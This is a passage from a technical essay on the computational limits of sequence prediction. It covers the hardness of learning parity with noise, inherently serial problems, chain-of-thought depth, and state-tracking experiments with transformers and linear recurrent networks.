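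Avrim Blum, Adam Kalai and Hal Wasserman published the best-known improvement on exhaustive search in 2003. Their algorithm needs roughly 2^(k/log k) steps and about as many examples, compared with 2^k steps for trying every subset. No one has proved that the problem is hard, but researchers still rely on the assumption that it is. *Learning Latent Algebraic Structure from Ambiguous Set Observations* (2026), for example, bases a hardness proof on that assumption.

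A small hidden Markov model can contain this problem. The model emits k random bits one at a time and then the noisy label. Its hidden state has to record only the current position, the bit just emitted and whether the count of ones in the secret positions so far is odd or even. That takes about four states per position, or about 400 for k = 100. Someone who knows the secret positions can predict the label with a single bit of running memory, but anyone else must first learn them from the output, which requires solving learning parity with noise.

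One predictable label in every 101 symbols would barely affect average error, so Sharan and colleagues added more labels, each with its own secret. With 100 random bits and 10 labels, their construction has about 215,000 states. If 5% of the labels are flipped, a predictor that never learns the secrets loses about 0.065 bits per symbol on average. By adjusting the number of bits and labels, they obtained a family in which k grows in proportion to log n / ε, the same quantity that sets the window length in the table method. For two symbols, the lower bound is slightly below what the table method requires, because the 2003 algorithm does slightly better than exhaustive search.

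Their bound for large alphabets, which has the same form as the table's requirements, rests on a different assumption, that it is hard to tell random sets of logical constraints from sets with a hidden solution. There is some evidence for this assumption too. Vitaly Feldman and colleagues proved it for algorithms that use only statistical averages of the data, which covers most known methods, and Pravesh Kothari and colleagues proved it for a powerful family of optimisation methods.

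Both bounds concern constructed families and apply only once n is large enough, with unspecified constants, so they can't be used to calculate how much data a particular sensor or text model needs. But if the hardness assumptions are true, the bounds rule out a general guarantee that faster chips will make it possible to learn every sequence that looks learnable.

### Knowledge and access compared with speed

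The table below compares ways of making a 100-bit secret easier to find. The figures come from simple arithmetic for an idealised version of the problem.

| Change | Work needed to find the secret |
|---|---|
| None: try every subset | about 10³⁰ candidates |
| A machine 1,000 times faster | the time that 10²⁷ candidates took before |
| No flipped labels | slightly more than 100 linear equations |
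| Knowledge that the secret has exactly three positions | 161,700 candidates |
| Freedom to choose the bits and see the label's exact probability | 101 questions |

Knowing the structure helps far more than speed here, but when s of the k positions matter, the number of steps still grows exponentially with s. *Constructive Approximation under Carleman's Condition, with Applications to Smoothed Analysis* (2025) describes the best-known algorithm as taking k^(cs) steps, with c below 1. That algorithm reduces the exponent by a constant factor, which faster chips cannot do.

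Other kinds of structure remove the difficulty. *Learning nonsingular phylogenies and hidden Markov models* gives an efficient learning algorithm for models whose transition matrices can be inverted, which roughly means that no hidden state behaves like a mixture of the others. The noisy parity construction does not meet this condition. *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (2024) lists other cases that avoid the difficulty, such as models in which each state leads to only a few others.

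The learner in the last row of the table succeeds because it can flip one bit at a time and see whether the label's probability changes. *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025) generalises this idea. Its learner can submit the beginning of any sequence and receive the exact probability of each possible next symbol, which lets it learn a broad class of sequence models, including noisy parity, in polynomial time. *Learning Hidden Markov Models Using Conditional Samples* (2023) studies a learner with weaker access, which chooses how a sequence begins but receives random continuations instead of exact probabilities. The paper shows that noisy parity meets the conditions of its learning theorem.

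A developer who trains a small language model on the outputs of a large one can have this kind of access, but a weather forecaster can't, because there is no way to obtain the atmosphere's probabilities for histories that never happened. The guarantee from Golowich and colleagues also requires the error of a simplified version of the model to fall quickly as that version's size (technically, its rank) grows. In OLMo 2, an open language model with a billion weights, they found that the error fell only as about the 0.1 power of the rank, much more slowly than the proof needs.

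### Prediction from compression

A learner that only observes can still predict much better than the table when the hidden Markov model is small. *Prediction from compression for models with infinite memory* (Han, Jiang and Wu, 2024) proves this with a method from data compression. A universal compressor is a program that compresses a sequence almost as well as a program designed for the model that produced it, without being given that model. It assigns a probability to each next symbol, and the extra bits it uses measure its prediction error. For a hidden Markov model, the total over N observations is roughly (n² + nd) log N extra bits. The average error per symbol therefore falls in proportion to log N / N, and the paper proves that no method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor when n and d are fixed.

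Earlier work had guaranteed only an error proportional to 1 / log N. At that rate, halving the error requires squaring the amount of data, as in the earlier example, where it rose from 10¹² to 10²⁴. At the new rate, halving the error takes slightly more than twice the data. For the model with 1,024 states and 4 symbols, again ignoring constants, a billion observations would reduce the error to about 0.01 bits, while the table needs a trillion contexts to reach 0.5 bits.

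The algorithm's drawback is its running time. It has to account for every possible path through the hidden states, and this takes time N raised to a power proportional to n² + nd. For two states and two symbols, n² + nd is 8, so the running time is polynomial but still long. For the 1,024-state model, n² + nd is about a million, and no computer will ever be able to run the algorithm. Han and colleagues also give a polynomial-time method for larger models, but it uses only a short window, and its error again falls in proportion to 1 / log N.

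They then showed that much of this loss is probably unavoidable. With two symbols and a number of states that grows somewhat faster than log N, no polynomial-time algorithm can beat the window method by more than a factor of about log log N, assuming that noisy parity is hard. That factor is only about 3 for a trillion observations. Under the assumption about logical constraints, if the number of symbols grows as a power of N, even a constant number of states can stop every polynomial-time algorithm from driving the error to zero.

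Han and colleagues leave two cases open. It is unknown whether an efficient algorithm can drive the error to zero when there are two symbols and the number of states grows as a power of N. Nobody has shown whether efficient algorithms must do worse than the optimum when the number of states is constant and the number of symbols grows only as a power of log N. Their paper also covers renewal processes, in which the gaps between events are independent draws from an unknown distribution, as the days between one driver's accidents might be. The best achievable error for these processes falls as 1/√N, but it is unclear how to reach it in polynomial time.

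### Average error and the steps that need a long memory

All of these guarantees concern average error, which can be low even when a predictor fails completely at the steps that matter most. A short-memory predictor has an average error of 0.09 bits per step on the source that repeats its first 10 bits after 100 random ones. If the random stretch is 10,000 bits long, the average error falls to 0.001 bits per step, although the predictor still does no better than chance on the repeated bits.

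Sharan and colleagues treat their theorem as partly a negative result. If a predictor with no long-term memory can score well on any process with modest I, a good score is weak evidence that a system has learned long-range structure. They suggest testing at selected steps, for example by asking questions about a text, or giving more weight to rare symbols. But they warn that a short-memory predictor might also do well on a reweighted score.

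Real text shows some of this imbalance. In *Short-Context Dominance*, Vakilian, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested three language models on passages from government reports, meeting transcripts and books. They gave each model only the last 32 tokens, then added earlier text until it confidently predicted the correct next token. In documents of 6,000 to 7,000 tokens, 75 to 80% of the predictions needed at most the last 96 tokens. The true share is probably lower, because they kept only tokens that the models had already predicted correctly and confidently, which leaves out many of the hard ones. The bias towards short contexts was weaker when they measured how much context a model needed to reproduce its full set of probabilities, not just its top choice.

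*What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?* (2024) reaches a different conclusion by comparing predictions before and after doubling the context, for contexts of 2,000 tokens and upwards. In almost all settings, more than 40% of tokens became easier to predict, and in every setting more tokens became easier than harder. Distant text therefore seems to help slightly with many tokens as well as a lot with a few. But some of the 40% must be noise, since the extra context also made many tokens harder to predict. The two findings are compatible, because distant text can make a token slightly easier to predict without being necessary for the right answer. Under either finding, average loss is not a good test of long memory.

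### How natural text compares with the hard cases

Language models have learned far more than the table method could. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible windows of 20 tokens, and no training set could cover a noticeable fraction of them. Natural text must therefore contain regularities that let a model generalise from the contexts in its training data to new ones.

One such regularity is that text gives partial clues, because pairs of distant words are correlated. In noisy parity with two or more secret positions, by contrast, any two symbols are statistically unrelated, and the pattern appears only when a learner combines exactly the right ones. In the stories that Cagnetta and colleagues measured, ten times more text extended the usable distance 3.7-fold, whereas for the table method with four symbols, ten times more data adds fewer than two symbols to the window.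 This comparison is limited because measuring pairs would miss any parity-like patterns in text.

Sharan and colleagues suggest that robustness is another difference. Changing a single secret bit in a parity problem reverses the correct label, whereas a reader can usually follow a sentence with a misspelt word. They hope sequences that remain predictable after such changes can be learned from only polynomial amounts of data, but they did not prove it.

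In another respect, text is harder than a hidden Markov model with a fixed number of states. Lufkin, Dawes and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language*, used four language models to estimate how much information a stretch of text shares with the next stretch of the same length, averaged across 500 books and 500 long scientific documents. This shared information, I, grew as the length raised to a power between 0.56 and 0.66, with no sign of levelling off as the length increased by three orders of magnitude. If I keeps growing in this way, I/ε does not give a fixed window for text.

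Lufkin and colleagues also measured how quickly the benefit of extra context shrinks. If their power law continues beyond the lengths they tested, halving the loss due to missing context requires a window 6 to 13 times as long, whereas a process with fixed I would need at most twice the window. The estimates depend on how well the language models predict, and Lufkin and colleagues caution that the measured gain may not equal the true mutual information. Computer code and formal proofs did not follow a single power law.

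This growth is large but not exponential. With attention, a window 6 to 13 times longer takes roughly 40 to 170 times the computation. If price-performance improves by 49% a year, that much more computation would be available at the same price in about 9 to 13 years, compared with 68 years for halving the error in the table example. This estimate includes only the computation needed to process the longer window, and the model would still need enough long documents to learn from.

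*L²M* (2025) proves that the state in which a model stores past text must also grow, at least as fast as the information shared between past and future text. If that information grows as text length to the power of 0.6, text ten times longer requires about four times as much stored state. A transformer's stored state grows in proportion to its context, which is faster than required, but a recurrent network with a fixed-size state will eventually be unable to store enough.

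## Proofs that some sequences must be computed step by step

Extra processors speed up only the part of a job that they can share. The computer designer Gene Amdahl made this point in 1967, and engineers now call it Amdahl's law. If a fraction s of the running time is serial, N processors make the job faster by a factor of

1 / (s + (1 − s) / N)

If 5% of the work is serial (s = 5%), 100 processors speed up the computation by a factor of 16.8 and 1,000 processors by a factor of 19.6. The speedup cannot exceed 20, because adding processors does not shorten the serial part.

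This limit assumes a job of fixed size. *Parallel Optimization* (2026) points out that when users scale a problem up to fit more processors, the serial part usually stays the same. If serial work takes 5% of the time on a machine with 1,000 processors, that machine does about 950 times as much as a single processor would in the same time. Developers gain in this way when they train on more sequences at once. With longer sequences, the serial part grows too if each step needs the result of the one before. Whether it has to grow depends on the rule that generates the sequence.

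### How theorists separate parallel from serial problems

Theorists model parallel computation as a circuit, a network of simple gates that each combine a few or many bits into one. Gates that do not depend on one another work at the same time. The number of gates measures the total work, and the length of the longest path from input to output is the circuit's serial depth.

A problem belongs to the class TC0 if circuits of one fixed depth can solve it for inputs of any length, using a number of gates that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length. The gates are AND, OR, NOT and majority, which outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. The larger class TC also lets the depth grow, as a power of the logarithm of the input length. Most theorists believe that the class P is larger still. It contains every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps that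 grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length.

Merrill, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?* that for inputs of 64,000 to a million tokens, the logarithm of the length is 16 to 20 and its square is 256 to 400. A computation that needs one step per token would take up to a million steps.

In *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) call a problem parallel if it lies in the complexity class TC and inherently serial if it does not. They hypothesize that many important tasks, including reasoning, decision-making and modelling physical systems, need more serial computation, and that more parallel computation alone will not be enough. In their Sudoku example, a solver can fill many blanks of an easy puzzle independently, while each blank in a hard puzzle depends on the others. Many easy puzzles may take as much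 total work as one hard puzzle, but adding people speeds up only the easy ones.

The argument assumes that some problem in P lies outside TC, which nobody has proved. If the two classes were equal, no problem in P would have to be computed step by step. The evidence that they differ comes from P-complete problems, because a fast parallel method for any one of them would yield a fast parallel method for every problem in P. The standard example is computing a circuit's output from its input bits. Evaluating the gates in order is easy, but decades of research have produced no fast parallel method that works for all circuits.

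### Rules that allow no known shortcut

Very simple rules can be P-complete. Rule 110 is a cellular automaton, in which a fixed rule produces each row of cells from the one before. A cell is black in the next row if it or its right-hand neighbour is black now, unless the cell and both its neighbours are black. A computer can update a whole row at once, but it apparently has to produce every row in between to find a cell's colour after N rows.

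A lookup table could replace those rows. The colour after N rows depends on 2N + 1 starting cells, so the table needs 2^(2N+1) entries, about two million for 10 rows and 2.5 × 10³⁰ for 50. A wider computation can often replace a deeper one in this way, but its width grows exponentially with the depth it replaces.

Some automata have a shortcut. In Rule 90, a cell turns black if exactly one of its two neighbours is black. Because this rule is linear in binary arithmetic, its repeated effect stays simple. After 1,024 rows, a cell is black if exactly one of the two cells 1,024 places to its left and right was black at the start, so a single comparison replaces 1,024 updates. Researchers don't expect to find such a formula for Rule 110, because its starting row can encode a computer program, which the automaton then runs. Turlough Neary and Damien Woods proved in 2006 that this encoding is efficient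 enough to make predicting Rule 110 P-complete.

Colliding particles can compute in the same sense. Edward Fredkin and Tommaso Toffoli showed in 1982 that billiard balls bouncing off walls and one another can act as logic gates, so predicting where the balls end up can amount to running a program. This difficulty is separate from sensitivity to the starting point, because a forecaster who knew every position to the required precision would still have to work through the collisions in order. But the proof relies on a very careful arrangement of the balls, and some physical systems can be predicted without simulating every step. A formula gives the position of a single planet orbiting a star on any date, and an engineer can find the pressure of a gas without tracking its molecules.

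In video prediction, lost information can create a serial problem. A system that records the position and speed of every object can compute the next frame with one short update. But if a ball rolls behind a screen and the system keeps no record of it, the system has to go back to the last frame that showed the ball and work through every hidden collision since. Training a model only to predict the next frame does little to make it keep records of hidden objects. Liu and colleagues suggest that this may help explain physical errors in generated video, but they did not test the idea.

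For sequential decisions, they prove a stronger result. In their test case, an agent sees a circuit with its input bits filled in and a plain chain of gates of known length. The agent picks a gate from one of the two, the other disappears, and the agent continues picking gates from the one that remains. If every gate it picked outputs 1, the reward is the depth of the deepest gate picked. Otherwise, the reward is zero. To choose well at the start, the agent must know the depth of the deepest gate in the circuit that outputs 1.

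Lefteris Kirousis and Paul Spirakis proved in 1988 that even estimating this depth to within a constant factor is P-complete. So if TC is smaller than P, then for any parallel decision rule and any fraction, however small, there is a version of the task in which the rule earns less than that fraction of the best possible reward. The task is artificial, but it shows that settling for a roughly good decision does not, in general, make a problem parallel.

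### Which designs can compute serial problems

A transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC0 if it must answer immediately after reading its input. The same is true of plain feedforward networks and of simple linear state-space models such as Mamba, whose linear recurrences a scan can process. This restriction assumes that the network's width grows at most polynomially with the input length and that its numbers have limited precision. Liu and colleagues list three designs that avoid this restriction: recurrent networks with non-linear updates, networks that repeat their layers, and transformers that write a chain of thought (intermediate text) before answering.

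For recurrent networks, this depends on how much information the hidden state can hold. Merrill and colleagues prove that a non-linear recurrent network can solve P-complete problems if that information may grow as a power of the sequence length. If the state holds only a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the length, the problem stays in TC. A 20-bit state, for example, has about a million possible values. For each input symbol, a machine could tabulate where every value leads, then merge neighbouring tables in pairs, as a linear scan merges updates. This takes few rounds, but each extra bit doubles the size of the tables, so the method is useless for a network whose state holds thousands of bits. In practice, such a network usually has to process its input step by step, even where theory allows a shortcut.

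Linear designs also differ in what they can compute. Newer ones, such as DeltaNet and RWKV-7, can solve problems that most theorists place outside TC0. This adds very little serial time, since according to Merrill and colleagues, the circuits for these designs need to be only about three times as deep as a transformer's at lengths of 64,000 to a million tokens. Everything these designs can compute still lies within TC.

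Diffusion models start from random noise and remove a little of it in each of many serial steps, with each step working on the result of the last. Liu and colleagues prove that these steps add almost no computational power if the network that removes the noise is limited to TC0. Any problem that such a model solves with high probability, even with unlimited steps, is already in TC0.

The proof uses an earlier bound by Gen Li and Yuling Yan on how far the distribution of a diffusion model's outputs can be from the one it should produce. With T steps, the error shrinks roughly as d/T, where d is the number of dimensions in which correct outputs vary. If d stays fixed as the problem grows, some fixed number of steps is enough to make the right answer more likely than not. Each step is a pass through a network of fixed depth, so the total depth is also fixed. To remove the randomness, the proof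 takes a majority vote over many runs with suitable random seeds. It shows that such seeds exist but gives no quick way to find them.

Experimental results fit the theorem fairly well. Liu and colleagues cite work in which image quality levelled off at about 300 steps and a text model scored about the same with 32 steps as with 1,024. The theorem does not cover poorly trained models or outputs whose dimension grows with the problem, as may happen when a model writes a longer text for a harder question.

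### How much a few more layers add

The limit on transformers applies when depth stays fixed while the input grows without bound. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) shows that a transformer whose depth grows only in proportion to the logarithm of the input length can simulate any finite automaton, a machine that moves among a fixed set of states as it reads symbols. Most theorists believe that a transformer of fixed depth can't do this for every automaton.

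The construction uses the same pairwise merging of tables, with one table per symbol. For a sequence of n symbols, the transformer needs

4 · ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers

where the brackets mean rounding up. Doubling the sequence therefore adds only four layers. By this formula, 32 layers can handle 64 symbols and 80 layers about 262,000. Merrill and Sabharwal quote 107 and 440,000 because they leave out the rounding. Extra width is a poor substitute, since at fixed depth it would have to grow faster than any power of n.

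Another construction decides whether a path connects two points in a network. It first records which pairs of points share a direct link, then which pairs have a path of at most two links between them, then at most four, and so on. For n points it needs 18 + 2 · ⌈log₂ n⌉ layers, so 32 layers cover 128 points and 80 layers would cover about two billion. But it also needs n³ blank tokens as working space, which is about two million for 128 points and around 10²⁸ for two billion, so memory would limit the number of points long before depth did.

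A developer can supply the extra depth by running the same layers repeatedly. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025) proves that such a transformer can solve exactly the problems in TC if it has enough blank tokens and the number of repeats grows as a power of the logarithm of the input length. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) finds that similar results hold for different types of attention and different widths. Problems outside TC require the number of repeats to grow faster, for instance in proportion to the input length, which eliminates the time saved by parallel processing.

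### Why chain of thought turns throughput into latency

Chain of thought adds serial depth without changing the network. Each token a model writes becomes part of its input, so a result from the last layer returns to the first. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a 96-layer transformer reads 32,768 tokens in 96 serial steps, one per layer, because it processes all positions together. Writing 32,768 tokens takes more than three million serial steps, because each token must pass through all 96 layers before the next can start.

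*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves that a transformer of fixed depth can compute anything a circuit with T gates can if it writes T intermediate tokens. The model can write the value of one gate per token, using attention to look up the earlier values that the gate needs. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) proves that, for an input of length n, a number of tokens proportional to n is enough to simulate any finite automaton. If the number of tokens may grow as any fixed power of n, the model can solve exactly the problems in P.

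Very short chains of thought add little to what a parallel machine can compute. If a model reads n tokens and writes only about log₂ n, each a 0 or a 1, there are only about n possible chains. A parallel machine could check every step of every chain at the same time and keep the one in which each token is what the model would have written. For a million-token input, the chains are about 20 tokens long and there are about a million of them. A chain of 1,000 such tokens has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possibilities, which is too many for any machine to check.

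These theorems show that suitable weights exist but don't show that training will find them, and they assume slightly idealised versions of attention. Merrill and Sabharwal note that running a large model for a number of steps that grows as a high power of the input length is probably impractical.

A long chain of steps makes the user wait. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) measured the reasoning text of a Gemini model on planning puzzles and found that, whenever the model succeeded, it wrote about 47 tokens for each step of the shortest plan. Failures clustered near the maximum length of the reasoning text. If the ratio held for a plan of 1,000 steps, the model would write 47,000 tokens. At 114 tokens a second, the maximum speed of a 70-billion-weight model on one GB300, this would take nearly seven minutes. Adding chips to serve other users would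 not shorten the wait. The steady ratio fits the idea that the model simulates the plan step by step, but it doesn't prove that a shorter chain would fail.

Parallel hardware can run many chains at once, but whether this is a good substitute for one longer chain depends on the task. Liu and colleagues cite experiments on four mathematics benchmarks in which one longer chain beat a majority vote among shorter ones that used the same total number of tokens. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that ten separate attempts helped only when each attempt had enough compute to make progress. The gain varied widely between benchmarks and was generally smaller for newer models.

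Serial steps can also be wasted. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) reviews methods that have a model repeatedly revise its own answer, and finds no demonstration that standard models produce better answers this way than by independent attempts. It argues that the revisions tend to settle into repeating earlier answers. This is consistent with the proofs, where each new token computes something the previous ones had not. Rewriting the same answer ten times takes ten times as long as writing it once, but doesn't advance the computation.

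### Lookup in place of state tracking

Many tasks that look sequential do not require a model to follow every update. Suppose a story mentions hundreds of objects, and near the end Anna puts the watch in the drawer. A reader can find the watch by looking for its latest mention. In a shell game, by contrast, a coin lies under one of several cups, and the text describes only which cups change places. No single sentence gives the coin's position, so the reader has to combine the swaps. Working out the current hidden state from a series of updates is called state tracking.

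Transformers often seem to rely on lookup. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave language models descriptions of seven boxes, followed by instructions to add, remove or move objects, and then asked what one box contained. They also trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to read information from a model's internal activity. In CodeLlama-13B, an open model, a probe for whether an object was in the box being asked about was right almost 90% of the time, against 50% by chance. Probes for which box each mentioned object was in were right less than 30% of the time, against about 12% by chance.

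The model gathered the relevant instructions in parallel once the question named a box, so it did not seem to track all seven boxes as it read. Tang and colleagues also did not find it working through those instructions one by one in successive layers. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (2026) similarly describes a model that stored swaps in compact form and applied them only when it had to answer.

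Lookup suits parallel hardware, but it can produce errors. Tang and colleagues found that when an object was removed from a box, CodeLlama marked the object in a way that made its name less likely in answers about any box, not only the one it had left. They predicted several kinds of error from this and confirmed them in the model's behaviour. They suspect that the puzzles encourage lookup because the instructions name every object explicitly. Probes of this kind can miss information that a model stores in a more complicated form.

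Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026) explain in *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* why tracking a changing state is awkward for a transformer. Its layers pass information only upwards. If each state depends on the previous state and the new input, the model has to compute it in a higher layer than the previous one, and after enough updates it runs out of layers. Pairwise merging avoids this for some rules, but training may not find a solution even when one is proven to exist. Repeating the layers only delays the problem unless the number of repeats grows with the length of the sequence.

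Mozer and colleagues asked Gemini 3 (Fast) to think of a number between 1 and 100. It answered "lower" to a guess of 60, "lower" to 41 and then "higher" to 70, which no number satisfies. A version that reasons before it answers wrote down 42 as its number but still answered "lower" when the user guessed 42. These are single conversations, and Mozer and colleagues say that developers may have trained other models to avoid this mistake. Still, the second conversation shows that writing a state down is not enough if the model fails to use it.

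The alternative is full recurrence, which passes the state from the top of the network back to the bottom at every step. The network can then track state over sequences of any length, but it loses the parallel training that helped transformers displace recurrent networks.

### What worst-case proofs leave open

If a problem is proven to be inherently serial, no parallel method can solve every instance of it. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a parallel method may still solve most instances that occur in practice, and that the average case may be much easier than the worst. The proofs also apply as inputs grow without limit, while real inputs are finite. Liu and colleagues list mathematical question answering among their serial problems, but a large model could have enough layers to solve a school problem with six dependent calculations. Methods such as Gonzalez's can also compute a system's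 states in a few parallel rounds if the influence of past states fades.

An approximate or less detailed answer is often good enough. A mathematician can show that a number is not prime without finding its factors, and finding them appears to be far harder. An agent can limit the length of the chain of steps by planning 20 moves ahead and estimating the value of what follows. But some problems, such as the circuit task, stay serial even when a rough answer would do, so whether approximation helps has to be checked case by case.

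Serial work can also be done during training instead of during use. According to Liu and colleagues, a long serial search may discover a good decision rule that a network can then store and apply quickly. Their theorems do little to establish how much of training itself must be serial, and the team reports trying and failing to prove results about this. For problems harder than P, the amount of computation is likely to be a bigger obstacle than the need to do it in sequence.

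### Hardware that shortens a serial chain

Adding arithmetic units does not shorten a serial chain, so Liu and colleagues call for higher clock speeds and less data movement, citing Cerebras's wafer-sized chip as an example of less data movement. *Recurrence-Complete Frame-based Action Models* (2025) describes training a serial model as close to a worst case for current chips, because the work consists of many small operations that wait for memory, take time to launch and often require the main processor. Better software can remove some of this overhead, but the running time still grows with the length of the sequence.

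How quickly a chain of dependent steps speeds up depends on what limits each step. If the limit is clock speed, growth of 3% a year would take about 23 years to halve the running time. Chain of thought has sped up faster because it is mostly limited by memory bandwidth, and bandwidth growth of 30% a year halves the memory delay in under three years for a model of fixed size. Once more bandwidth barely helps, an algorithm that needs half as many dependent steps saves as much time as two decades of clock-speed growth at the recent rate.

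## Experiments on artificial sequences

Researchers often train networks on artificial sequences to find out whether they learn in practice what the proofs show to be possible. When a forecast of a real record fails, the cause may be too little data, a noisy sensor, an unsuitable network or an unpredictable process. With an artificial sequence, the experimenter knows the rule, can produce as many examples as the training needs, and can change one property, such as length, while keeping everything else the same. However, the results apply to real data only if real data contain the same difficulty.

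### Keeping track of five objects

A common test of state tracking is a version of the shell game. Five cups start in the order A B C D E. Swapping the cups in positions 1 and 3 gives C B A D E. Swapping positions 3 and 5 then gives C B E D A, and swapping 2 and 4 gives C D E B A, so cup E ends up third. If the first two swaps happen in the opposite order, cup E ends up first. A network therefore has to combine all the swaps in the right order.

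Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, trained networks to combine rearrangements of five objects, using the 60 that take an even number of swaps. Each input token stood for one rearrangement, and the network had to report the combined result after every token. They also used two easier tasks with 60 possible states. One was addition on a 60-hour clock, where order makes no difference. In the other, order matters, but fixed-depth circuits can still compute the answer. For each sequence length, they looked for the smallest number of layers that reached 90% accuracy on new sequences.

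A recurrent network with a single layer solved all three tasks at every length tested. In the two tasks where order matters, transformers needed more layers as the sequences grew. So did the linear state-space models S4 and Mamba, although they never needed more layers than the transformer. Schöne, Rahmani and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with the newer Mamba2 and all 120 rearrangements in *Implicit Language Models are RNNs*. Mamba2 needed at least 16 layers for sequences of 32 rearrangements, and the 16-layer network failed on sequences longer than those it was trained on.

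The five-object result agrees with the proofs about fixed depth. The result for the easier task is more surprising, because in theory that task doesn't require extra layers. These designs may be weaker than the circuits in the proofs, or a shallow solution may exist that training fails to find. Merrill and colleagues don't rule out either explanation.

The five-object task has been described as inherently sequential, but it does not meet the stricter definition that Liu and colleagues use in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*. Five objects can be rearranged in 120 ways, and any two rearrangements in a row are equivalent to one of those 120. A machine can therefore merge neighbouring rearrangements in pairs, with all the pairs handled at once, which takes 5 rounds for 32 rearrangements and 20 rounds for a million. The task thus tests whether a fixed number of layers is enough for every length.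 A transformer that fails it might succeed with a few more layers, and the failure is not evidence about problems such as Rule 110, for which nobody knows a parallel shortcut.

How a problem is written also affects how hard it is. Merrill and colleagues prove that following a chess game is at least as hard as the five-object task if the record gives only the starting and finishing squares of each move. Standard notation also names the piece, which may make the game easier to follow.

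### Linear updates that can swap

A linear network that can represent a swap can track the five objects and still use a scan. Merrill and colleagues showed this by giving each input its own matrix for updating the state. One layer of this network learned the task at every length they tried, as the recurrent network had.

Using a full matrix for every input takes a lot of computation, and later designs use matrices that require less. DeltaNet, for example, multiplies the part of its state along one direction by 1 − β and leaves the rest unchanged. In the original design β lies between 0 and 1, so an update can preserve, shrink or erase that part but can't reverse its sign. Swapping two numbers x and y requires such a reversal, because it leaves their sum unchanged but turns the difference x − y into y − x, multiplying it by −1. Riccardo Grazzi and colleagues therefore allowed β to go up to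 2, so that 1 − β can reach −1.

In *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs*, Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026) tested this change on text that resembles a language model's training data. They generated Python sessions in which commands rearrange five variables and occasional print statements reveal part of the current state. Each network had 280 million parameters and trained on sessions of up to 64 commands. DeltaNet with the extended range tracked the variables perfectly in all five training runs and also worked on longer sessions with fewer print statements. The original DeltaNet and a transformer did not learn to track the variables reliably.

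Siems and colleagues then found that a single attention-like unit in one of the network's layers was responsible. It had learned to set β close to 2 most of the time, which produces the sign reversal that the theory requires. Restricting β to the original range in that unit made the predictions much worse, while doing the same to any other unit in the layer had no effect.

They also fine-tuned Qwen3, a pretrained transformer with 0.6 billion parameters, on such sessions. It could follow simple swaps when a print statement came after every command, but its accuracy dropped as the print statements became rarer. With full rearrangements, it failed unless a print statement followed every command. The model seemed to rely on frequent reminders of the state instead of tracking it.

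*Kalman Linear Attention* (2026) takes a different approach that doesn't need linear updates. The part of its state that records certainty changes by a formula of this form:

h(t) = (a · h(t−1) + b) / (c · h(t−1) + d)

Two of these updates in a row are equivalent to one with new values of a, b, c and d. A scan can therefore merge them, and the network solved the five-object task with a fixed number of layers. This method doesn't extend to much more complex formulas. According to Gonzalez, Laurent Hyafil and H. T. Kung showed in 1975 that parallel processors speed up linear recurrences but in general can't speed up recurrences that use ratios of higher-degree polynomials, such as those containing h².

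By mid-2026 the five-object task had lost much of its value as a test. *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level* (2026) reports that some linear networks already solve it almost perfectly, and recommends tasks in which new characters or variables appear along the way and the relations among them change, as in stories and programs. Siems and colleagues add that designs with better state tracking have so far brought only modest gains on real-world tasks.

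### When some updates are hidden

In the shell game, the network receives every swap as input. Real programs also depend on random numbers, user input and replies from other computers, which the program's text may not show. Suppose a program swaps two variables only if a random number is below 0.5. A reader who can't see that number has to treat both orders as equally likely until a print statement reveals the order.

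The correct method keeps a probability for every possible state. When a print statement rules out some states, the reader sets their probabilities to zero and divides the others by their total, so they add up to 1 again. A linear update can set probabilities to zero, but it can't divide by a total that depends on the probabilities themselves. Without the division, the numbers get smaller each time the program reveals something. Siems and colleagues constructed sequences in which the natural linear representation shrinks exponentially.

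If every print statement ruled out half of the remaining probability, 100 of them would leave about 10^(−30) of the original total. In exact arithmetic, one division at the end would correct this, but a real network has limited precision and may lose such small values among its rounding errors. A non-linear recurrent network can rescale at every step, so it may have an advantage that the standard five-object test does not reveal.

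### Repeating a parallel network until it settles

Schöne and colleagues' implicit models feed a network's output back into it until the output nearly stops changing. Each repetition processes the whole sequence in parallel, and together the repetitions make each state a non-linear function of the one before. An implicit version of Mamba2 trained on sequences of 32 rearrangements solved sequences of up to 128 by using more repetitions.

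To see how many repetitions training requires, the researchers generated sequences of 256 tokens in which only 10% of the tokens rearranged the five objects. The rest belonged to a task that ordinary networks can handle. After training with as few as 8 repetitions, the network could handle test sequences in which half the tokens were rearrangements, though it could repeat as often as it needed during the test. A recurrent network would take 256 steps in a row, 32 times as many as the 8 repetitions. Conventional Mamba2 models did no better than chance on the same test.

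Schöne and colleagues suspect that natural text has a similar mixture, with many easy tokens and a few that require state tracking. They trained implicit language models with up to 1.3 billion parameters on 207 billion tokens, and the models scored higher on standard benchmarks than ordinary versions. However, every repetition processes the easy tokens as well as the hard ones, so the method uses extra arithmetic to shorten the chain of steps. This is worthwhile on accelerators because their throughput improves much faster than their latency.

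In *M²RNN*, Mishra, Tan and colleagues (2026) keep the step-by-step computation and try to make better use of it. They think older recurrent networks did badly at language mainly because their states were too small. M²RNN stores its state as a matrix instead of a list of numbers, which gives it more memory and turns each step into a matrix multiplication, the operation that modern GPUs perform most efficiently. On a test with three objects, it tracked the state perfectly on sequences longer than those in training.

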